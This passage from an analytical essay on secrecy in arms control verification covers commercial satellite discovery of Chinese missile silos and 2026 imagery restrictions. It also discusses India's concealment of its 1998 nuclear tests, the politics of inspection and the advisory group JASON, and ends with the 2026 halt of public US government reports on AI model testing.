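| 1986 | French SPOT-1 launched | About 10 metres |
| Late 1980s | Soviet images on sale | 5 metres |
| 1999 | Ikonos, an American commercial satellite, launched | About 1 metre |
| 2000s | US regulator allows sharper images | 50 centimetres |
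| 2010s | US regulator relaxes the limit again | 25 centimetres |
| 2010s | Planet's small Dove satellites provide almost daily coverage | 3 to 4 metres |
| 2021 | US regulator licenses a company called Albedo | 10 centimetres |

American spy satellites still produce better pictures than most of those on sale, which show details of about 30 centimetres. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch that showed details of about 10 centimetres. Amateurs used the viewing angle and the shadows to trace it to a KH-11 satellite. Krass had calculated in 1985 that the best military satellites could show details of 10 to 15 centimetres. The tweet mainly showed that he had been about right, although Morić and Korda (2025) write in *Inspections without Inspectors* that nobody outside government had known what these satellites could do.

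Cost still limits what outsiders can do, and research groups often depend on companies to give them images. Morić and Korda thank three companies for sharing theirs. Images can also come with conditions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a private research organisation that atomic scientists founded in 1945, had to take down some pictures of Chinese silos temporarily. Its *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* explained that the satellite company Maxar did not allow anyone to lay its images over a competitor's.

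### The silo fields of 2021

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in China's Gansu province. He had been working with the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis on a survey of Chinese missile units. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth credit the discovery to Planet's Dove satellites, which photograph huge areas almost every day at a coarse resolution of 3 metres. Searching all of Gansu would have taken about 5,500 high-resolution images, each covering about 30 square miles (78 square kilometres).

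A silo is hard to recognise at a resolution of 3 metres. The shaft of an American Minuteman silo is 7.6 metres wide, or two to three pixels in a Dove image. Eveleth instead looked for the large shelters that Chinese builders put over the holes while they work. Analysts already knew these shelters from Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, where silo parts had been visible beside them. At Yumen, some images taken before the shelters went up showed round pits. The sites were about 3 kilometres apart, and trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected groups of ten sites to possible launch control centres.

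The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021) acknowledged that some people had suggested the sites were for wind turbines. A wind farm would also have regular spacing, cable trenches and round foundations, so the shelters are better evidence of silos than the layout is. They match the shelters at Jilantai, and a turbine foundation would hardly need one.

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) then found a second field near Hami, 380 kilometres north-west of Yumen, and Planet supplied sharper pictures of it. FAS's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported that builders had put up shelters over at least 14 silos and cleared the ground for another 19. FAS estimated that the field would eventually have about 110 silos, inferring some 70 per cent of them from the outline of the grid. The Arms Control Association's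 *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reported that in August a US Air Force research institute publicly identified a third field, in Inner Mongolia. Although the institute was part of the government, it could name the site publicly because it had used commercial images.

The three finds support each other less than they seem to, because they all depend on recognising the same type of construction site, and a mistake about Jilantai would have affected them all. The response of American officials was more independent evidence, since they also had secret intelligence. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, tweeted a link to a news story about Hami and wrote, "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). The Chinese foreign ministry said it was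 not aware of the situation. In August the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Charles Richard, encouraged outside analysts to keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*.

Analysts outside government revealed China's missile silo fields to the public, but the US government had probably seen many of the silos already. Morić and Korda think so too. *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave the outside analysts all the credit in its headline. Strategic Command benefited from somebody else publishing the pictures, because it could then point to the silos without revealing what its own cameras could see.

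The outsiders' work helped Strategic Command make its case, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that building more American nuclear weapons in response would probably achieve nothing good and might lead China to build still more. FAS credited four private foundations for supporting its report. Government analysts had used FAS's work before. According to FAS's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, the Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress credited FAS for a silo that the group had described at Jilantai in 2019.

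None of the images showed how many missiles the silos would hold. FAS estimated that Chinese intercontinental missiles then carried about 185 warheads. If China put one single-warhead missile in each of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami, the total would rise to 415. With three warheads per missile, it would be 875. But Lewis thought China might be building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker could not tell which were loaded. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. At that ratio, the 230 silos would hold ten missiles, and with one warhead each the total would be 195. Eveleth, who was writing with Lewis, took no position on whether China was building extra silos.

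### A wrong date and a small community

Lewis and Eveleth documented one mistake of their own. They first told people that construction at Yumen had begun after February 2021. When they looked more closely at older images, they found work they had overlooked and moved the start back to March 2020. CNN's Brad Lendon reported that the researchers had compared new images with ones from the previous four months. That probably explains the error, since four months before late June is late February.

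The correction did not change the number of silos, and Lewis and Eveleth still thought that most of the construction had taken place after February 2021. But it put the start of the project almost a year earlier, which matters for working out why China began it. Planet's archive made the mistake easy to correct, and anyone with access to the archive could have found the mistake, whereas outsiders had waited about 25 years for the main technical arguments about the 1979 flash.

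The published reports also still give different areas for the Yumen field. Lewis and Eveleth put it at about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), while FAS put it at 800 square kilometres. Spaced 3 kilometres apart on a plain grid, 120 silos would take up about 1,100 square kilometres. The two groups may have drawn the boundary differently.

Few people do this work. Lewis and Eveleth's post and the sources that Morić and Korda cite name about nine analysts who found the new Chinese silos or helped to map and count China's missile forces. If similar groups follow Russia, North Korea, Iran and a few other countries, there might be 50 to 100 outside analysts in total, far fewer than the photo interpreters who worked in secret during the Cold War. This guess leaves out journalists and company staff, some of whom now do similar work. In 2026, for example, Reuters reported more than 80 concrete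 launch pads near the Hami silos, according to Asia Times.

Even at this size, the community is a large change from the SALT II debate of 1979, when academics had no such pictures.

### Who can stop the pictures

American companies need a government licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government may restrict them for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The government is also their main customer, so it can often get what it wants by asking. In March 2025 it briefly cut off Ukraine's access to Maxar images that the US had been paying for.

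The war the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 led to much wider restrictions. In early March, Planet started delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access to images of parts of the region. Both companies had federal contracts and said no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet had consulted experts "inside and outside of government".

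On 4 April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, and that Planet would comply. The company would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The policy applied to images from 9 March onwards, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). Space.com quoted an expert's warning in its headline, *'It probably will start a precedent'*.

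SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images by July, but the company restricted them again that autumn at the government's request. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the images help people assess harm to civilians, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to a New York Times report relayed in NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

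Officials said they feared that Iran would use the images to target American forces. Abdel-Ghani (2026) relayed a New York Times report under a headline that gives a different motive, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. Withholding the images would both hinder Iranian targeting and conceal the strikes' impact, so the policy alone doesn't show which the government wanted more.

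Iran had other suppliers. *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks*, by More, reported that the State Department sanctioned the Chinese company Chang Guang and three other entities in May 2026 for providing images that helped Iran attack American forces. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the areas American companies withheld. The restrictions may still have made targeting slower or less accurate, but researchers who relied on Planet probably had more trouble replacing its images than Iran did.

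Companies also protect the forces of some countries more than others. Vantor said it had never given news outlets images of American, NATO or other allied forces. An outside analyst can therefore study Chinese silos more easily than some American deployments, which is a problem for verifying an agreement that binds both sides.

### Opening silo doors for satellites

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty was due to expire in February 2026. In November 2025, Morić and Korda proposed keeping the treaty's limits and replacing the inspectors with satellites.

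The two governments would exchange data on their weapons again and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as in the treaties of the 1970s. They would also make their weapons easier for satellites to observe, an arrangement Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means". The inspecting side would choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time, and the owner would open the hatch as a satellite passed over. This resembles Krass's example of the missile shelters, except that here the inspecting side chooses what to open. The owner would remove a missile's nose cover to show how many warheads it carries. The owner could also paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers that a satellite could read.

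Secretly loading a missile into a silo would risk detection. The Sandia laboratory estimated in 2000 that loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and heavy vehicles. Radar satellites, which send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, can look for these vehicles at night and through cloud. Morić's slides give the average gap between commercial satellite passes over the northern hemisphere as under two hours for radar and under six hours for ordinary cameras. A 12-hour operation would therefore coincide with about six radar passes. But those averages are for a resolution of 5 metres, and recognising the support vehicles requires a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, so fewer of the passes might be useful.

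Commercial images may not be sharp enough to show whether an open silo contains a missile. Morić and Korda give the example of an image of a submarine with open hatches, taken at a resolution of 30 centimetres, which shows five bumps that could be missile canisters or just seals to keep water out. The fins that distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear B-52 bombers are about 30 centimetres long, or one pixel in such an image. Government satellites with a resolution of 10 centimetres could probably do better, but their pictures are secret. The public could therefore count the silos, but would again have to rely on governments to know how many were loaded.

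Even a perfect picture could not show whether a warhead was real or a decoy. Morić and Korda argue that counting would still set an upper limit, because a state would gain little by pretending to have more warheads than it did. An owner could put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or hide a loaded missile under a cover. Satellites would also miss a few warheads being moved in or out of storage. To make this easier to detect, the owner could lay sand or metal chains across the access roads. A truck would disturb them, and comparing radar echoes from two satellite passes could reveal the change.

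Morić and Korda support their case with a January 2025 statement in which the US government expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. The last inspection had taken place years earlier, so remote monitoring was still useful. But the government relied on all its secret intelligence as well as satellite pictures, and a finding that Russia had not cheated does not prove that the government would have caught a violation. Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely to detect cheating than one with inspectors.

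The proposal's main advantage over the treaties of the 1970s is that a government could publish a commercial satellite image of a suspected violation without exposing its own satellites. This would work in a crisis only if the images stayed on sale, so the agreement would need a rule that stops either government from asking companies to withhold images of the sites covered by the agreement.

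## The case for secrecy, and other explanations of the difference

Replacing inspectors with commercial satellites would work best if both countries wanted others to see that they were complying with the limits. A country that wants to hide its activities can use what it knows about the satellites to avoid detection, as India did before its nuclear tests of May 1998.

### How India hid its preparations

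In late 1995, American analysts thought satellite pictures showed India preparing a test at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert, but they were far from certain. In declassified e-mails that Burr published, they puzzled over cables that looked different from one picture to the next and called the evidence "clear as mud". In December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site. He warned that a test would "backfire", and India did not test.

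A new Indian government prepared again for a nuclear test in 1998. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), Indian officials had learned from the photograph which signs American analysts looked for. Crews now worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spot by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled to Pokhran in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues to look like the site's maintenance staff. On 11 May, India set off three nuclear explosions almost simultaneously, and the United States had no warning.

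India also timed its preparations to avoid detection by satellites. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported for the Associated Press that CIA director George Tenet told legislators India had picked a season of frequent sandstorms, which blinded the satellites. A physicist in New Delhi told Diamond that the preparations only had to take place while the satellites were pointed elsewhere. Classification could have done little to prevent this, because anyone who tracks a satellite can predict when it will return.

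The photograph was probably not the main reason for the American failure. The United States had also missed India's first test, in May 1974, long before Wisner showed the photograph. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found the official reviews of the two failures "strikingly similar". The 1974 review blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies.

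In 1998 satellites took pictures that could have given warning of India's nuclear tests, but analysts did not study them in time. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said that only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, also attributes the failure to analysts' belief that a test would be irrational, which led them to discount the new ruling party's promise to "induct" nuclear weapons. More openness might not have corrected them, since at least one respected academic had just predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that India was unlikely to go openly nuclear.

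Clark adds that India faked preparations for an intermediate-range missile test on its east coast to draw the satellites away from Pokhran. Jeremiah doubted a similar story when reporters asked him about it.

Wisner's disclosure may also have done more good than harm. Jeremiah thought it had probably prevented a test in 1995 or 1996 and that the United States had "probably" suffered a little for it later. The benefit is uncertain too, because State Department analysts concluded in January 1996 that the prime minister was letting his scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

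The case is a good argument for protecting recent pictures, which are data but also reveal the method, because they show what an interpreter can recognise. It is a much weaker argument for keeping pictures from the public, because Wisner showed his photograph only to the government that was hiding the preparations, and American academics never saw it. He could have delivered the conclusion without the picture, but the Indians had asked why the United States suspected them, and they would have inferred even from an accusation without proof that something was visible.

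Seismic monitoring was more successful in 1998, although India had known for decades how it worked. According to Clark, seismic stations were the first to detect the explosions. Outside scientists could also use seismic data to check India's claims. India put the total yield of its 11 May tests at about 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15. Seismographs abroad recorded nothing from two further tests that India announced on 13 May.

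The harm from publishing a monitoring method depends on how easily a country can defeat it. Moving trucks at night takes almost no effort, but muffling a nuclear explosion by decoupling requires a huge cavity, no matter how much of the published research a country has read.

### What inspections give away

Secrecy can also protect the country under inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this need for secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and what else it contains. Greater access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes the base easier to attack.

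Their model has two states. State B is tempted to build weapons in secret, and state A watches. In each period, an attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, A finds out anyway. B gains G from a successful build-up. S is the total value that the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and A can offer B up to that much for keeping the deal. A discount factor, δ, reflects that both sides value the future slightly less than the present. B can be relied on to keep the deal if

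δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, and the periods are short enough to treat δ as 1. B then expects to gain 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 by cheating and to lose (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10, or 1 + 9τ, so A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If a successful build-up were worth 80, A would have to detect at least two-thirds.

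If A's satellites and spies can detect cheating on their own, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its territory, but A must not learn so much that attacking B becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. No deal is possible if detecting cheating requires more access than is safe for B. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

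Coe and Vaynman test this on several cases. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his security service. The same service hid Iraq's weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

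Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, but they failed to limit armies and air forces. The British Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French that the promise was worth little.

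The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better method can reduce the risk. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Its negotiators later proposed monitoring a single Soviet factory with a sensor that could identify departing missiles of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

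The trade-off is a strong reason to restrict data about the inspected country. Publishing the data could let third countries learn from them too, as Britain feared France would. But the trade-off is little reason to classify research on methods. The Soviet Union could hardly have accepted the factory sensor without knowing what it measured. Research on instruments that reveal less is most useful if scientists on both sides can examine it.

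The model assumes that B already knows its chance of being caught, so it also cannot show whether a government deters cheating better by hiding how well it can monitor.

Coe and Vaynman probably overstate the importance of the trade-off relative to politics. They attribute the 1987 treaty partly to Soviet leaders deciding that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Soviet factories had not become less secret, so the judgement of risk seems to have changed with the leadership. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before verification becomes the problem. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic political change a central role, according to New Books Network's summary.

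### Accusing a rival in private

A government may also keep a finding secret so that a rival can back down without public humiliation. In December 1995 the State Department opposed any public statement about India's preparations for a nuclear test because it thought one would be "counterproductive", and it asked Japan to raise the matter with India too. The New York Times published the story on 15 December, after its reporter followed up a lead from an expert outside government. The department then worried that Pakistan would react, and drafted a request for China to urge restraint. India still did not test, so the leak did not have the worst effect officials might have feared.

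The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that revealing violations can weaken a set of rules in two ways. Other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and they may feel more threatened by the cheater. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they argue that states often want to reveal a violation but fear exposing how they found it. An international organisation that can keep secrets may help by examining the intelligence and acting on it.

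Critics of arms control think this discretion mostly protects cheaters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Reagan administration's repeated public charges over Soviet nuclear tests are a large exception, but the worry is reasonable, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government is hiding a finding to spare a rival embarrassment or to avoid embarrassment itself.

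This argument for discretion justifies withholding a finding only until the rival has stopped or the accusation is public, and it doesn't justify classifying the methods.

### How much of the gap secrecy explains

Test-ban seismology had a large open research community, while satellite reconnaissance had almost no outside experts for decades. Secrecy may explain this contrast, but the two fields also differed in other ways.

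People study earthquakes for reasons unrelated to bombs, and universities already employed seismologists before the Pentagon began to fund them. Satellite pictures also had civilian uses, such as mapping and weather forecasting, but those uses did not require identifying missile silos. Seismic waves also cross borders and can be recorded abroad, whereas photographing a Soviet base required a camera overhead.

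Satellites also cost much more than seismographs. Planners estimated that each extra HEXAGON mission would cost $48 million. The Air Force's main programme for university seismology spent $3.3 million a year in the mid-1990s, so one mission would have paid for more than 14 years of it, even without adjusting for inflation. Governments built the satellites because they wanted military intelligence. SIPRI's 1985 study of monitoring technology calls verification the "junior partner" of that work and says that very few of the devices it describes were developed mainly for verification.

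Universities did not own satellites because of the cost, but they had no satellite pictures because the US government kept the pictures secret. The government also paid for the worldwide seismograph network, and it let anyone order copies of those records. It could have copied old satellite film cheaply too, as it eventually did with CORONA's.

Two other fields help to separate the causes.

| Field | Data open to outsiders | Related civilian work | Outside experts |
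| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-ban seismology | Mostly | Earthquake research | Many |
| Radionuclide monitoring | Partly | Radiation protection | Few |
| Satellite images before 1986 | Hardly any | Mapping and weather | Almost none |
| Commercial satellite images since 1999 | Yes, at a price | Mapping and weather | Perhaps 50 to 100 |

Open data made outside experts possible in radionuclide monitoring and satellite image analysis, but did not produce many of them. Anyone with a pump and a filter can collect radioactive dust, and Sweden published its measurements, yet radionuclide monitoring stayed a small field. Analysts outside government found China's missile silos once they could get suitable images, but their community was still small after two decades of high-resolution commercial imagery. Seismology had open data too, along with university departments to train people and a sponsor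 that paid them to do research.

Secrecy therefore probably explains most of the difference before commercial images went on sale, when outsiders had almost nothing to study, and much less of it since then. This judgement is rough because it rests on only four cases, and because the two fields with few outside experts also had less research money.

### Open research without steady money

Seismology itself shrank in places when its funding fell, although the secrecy rules had not changed. The National Research Council reports that ARPA put a growing share of its seismic budget into regional arrays and computer systems during the 1980s, and universities did less of the work. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to create a separate Air Force programme for university research, which ran from 1991 to 1996.

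This programme awarded $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. ARPA had given universities about $6 million a year until 1983, when the dollar was worth more. The new programme issued 57 grants or contracts. If it issued them all in those four years, they averaged about $230,000, enough for a small team for a year or two. But the programme had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. A professor who takes on a doctoral student needs money for several years, so a programme with unreliable funding can lose good researchers even when its budget looks adequate.

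Other agencies also paid for outside research, and the main sources together provided about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 the Pentagon planned to spend $8.8 million, over a quarter less than that total, and the Energy Department was also cutting its outside grants. The smaller sum had to cover underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radionuclides as well as seismology. These cuts came just after negotiators had completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which gave monitoring research a new purpose.

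The Energy Department's own $69.6 million programme went to four national laboratories. Satellite systems received $45.1 million of that, almost four times as much as seismic methods. The government was still spending heavily on monitoring, but much of the money went to work that universities did not do.

The sponsors also influenced the topics of open research. University proposals to the Air Force programme went through peer review, and then AFTAC and ARPA judged their relevance. The programme gave high priority to locating events and telling explosions from earthquakes, and low priority to detecting events. Researchers could publish their findings, but AFTAC, which ran secret monitoring, helped decide which projects were funded.

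### Cleared academics: the JASON group

Governments can also bring outside scientists into secret work. The best-known American example is JASON, a group of about 60 scientists with top-secret clearances who meet each summer in La Jolla, California, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump's war on science*. The group has studied defence and arms control since around 1960, and its clients have included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

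JASON's members can see evidence that other academics cannot, although each study depends on what the sponsor shows them. The public can see only some of the studies. Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017) put the classified share at half to three-quarters. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, which lists many of the unclassified studies, puts their share at about half. Some unclassified studies are also restricted, and the Federation's *JASON Abides* (2020) says that most JASON studies are classified or otherwise restricted.

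JASON insists on choosing its own members, so an administration cannot fill it with allies. The Defense Department chooses most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry. Sponsors assign most of JASON's formal studies, however, so a sponsor that does not want to hear about a weakness in its monitoring can ask about something else. Members also work on their own ideas, according to the Nautilus Institute's introduction to a report by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues.

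JASON also needs funding, and although its reputation helped it survive, it needed Congress as well. In 2019 the Pentagon tried to end the contract through which other agencies could commission studies, and offered to pay for a single study instead. The responsible office refused to explain the decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Congress then directed the department to make a new arrangement with JASON and expected a different Pentagon office to manage it, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. The group survived another contract competition in 2020.

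JASON is not very independent, because it relies on government agencies for its data, its money and most of its audience. Its members still have more freedom than agency staff, because professors can usually criticize the Pentagon without losing their university jobs. They can tell officials in private that a secret estimate is wrong, which most outside seismologists could not do in the dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

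When a JASON study is secret, the public does not know what the members found, and members who disagree with an official claim may be unable to say why. Even a published study may rely on data that nobody else can check. The National Academy of Sciences chooses its own members, as JASON does, but prefers unclassified work, which makes its reports easier to check. According to Nature, though, its reports can take years and it does no research of its own, so an agency that wants an answer by the end of the summer has good reason to ask JASON.

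## The 2026 move of US AI model testing behind classification

The US government's main centre for testing artificial intelligence began as a civilian office doing unclassified work. In early June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered other agencies to build a classified test.

The centre does AI evaluation, testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves. AI verification means checking that a state or company keeps a commitment about developing or using AI. Research on checking international agreements is a separate field from evaluation, but some commitments would be hard to check without evaluations. For example, if a company promised not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability, somebody would have to measure that ability.

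### What CAISI tested and what it published

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI's mandate included voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

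Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before public release. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, so some of this work could be secret even before Trump's order.

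Secondary reports disagree on whether CAISI had completed or published about 40 evaluations. The figure comes from NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which states that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some on advanced models still unreleased. It does not state that CAISI had published them. The total seems to include tests of models already on sale.

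CAISI published far fewer. Its best-known reports covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026. It also published methods papers, including one on the statistics of evaluating language models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Most of what CAISI knew about American models was therefore already unavailable to the public before June 2026. In May, the Commerce Department had also removed a description of the three newest agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

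### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

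| Step | Who acts or decides |
| --- | --- |
| Building the classified benchmark | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Setting the threshold | The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and White House officials |
| Asking whether a model is covered | The developer, if it wants to |
| Giving the government access to a covered model | The developer, if it wants to, for up to 30 days |
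| Choosing partners for early access | The developer and the government together |

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The extent of its director's authority under the order is slightly unclear. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director immediately after a clause about setting the threshold, so the phrase certainly covers the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to cover the decision on each model too. The White House probably meant that, although a later clause refers only to "the Federal Government" deciding whether a developer's model qualifies.

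The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, on the benchmark and the voluntary framework. But NIST is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult on the determination itself, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Under the order, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners would have the model before the public did, so the government might see it well over 30 days before it went on sale. News reports instead described the 30 days as a window before a model's wider release. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

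Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the government had other ways to put pressure on them. Later in June, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and a company deciding whether to volunteer would have been aware of this.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but allows agencies to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The instruction for CAISI to stop publishing came separately from the order.

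### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

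A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the report. Gizmodo got no immediate reply from the White House or CAISI. Transformer and the Associated Press later reported the halt as fact, but they may have relied partly on the Journal. There is good evidence that an instruction was given, but its exact wording, scope and duration are uncertain. If the halt was meant to give agencies time to set up the benchmark and the framework, it could end by their 1 August deadline, but if it was prompted by worries about misuse, it could last indefinitely.

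CAISI still published reports on Chinese models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a joint report on Kimi K3. Either the halt applied only to American models or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones.

Even these reports gave some information about American models. The July report on GLM-5.2 rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but its text gives only their average scores, not their names.

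If officials withheld reports without classifying them, they created something like the category between open and secret that the Reagan administration rejected for fundamental research in 1985. The 1985 directive probably did not forbid this, because CAISI's reports were the government's own assessments of commercial products rather than fundamental research.

The halt also made it harder to judge how the government used its test results. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export restrictions took it offline, but that the tests had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president apparently had more influence. The published evidence does not let outsiders compare CAISI's results with the decision, much as they could not compare the government's yield estimates with its accusations against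 the Soviet Union.

### Objections from Congress and outside experts

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His letter is dated 26 June, and his office released it on 30 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he objected to losing the public reports and wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

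Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He requested an answer by 1 September. Khanna was especially concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these and publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

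That omission is hard to justify by the danger of cyberattacks. A finding that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views on Taiwan, for instance, would not help anybody break into a computer. CAISI may have had another reason, such as a staff shortage, but Khanna was right to ask for an explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists, whose analysts had helped find China's missile silos, objected to the order itself. In October its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the NSA's director should not both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency could catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, check the assessments. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts limit outside work, so they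 would not depend on AI companies for money.

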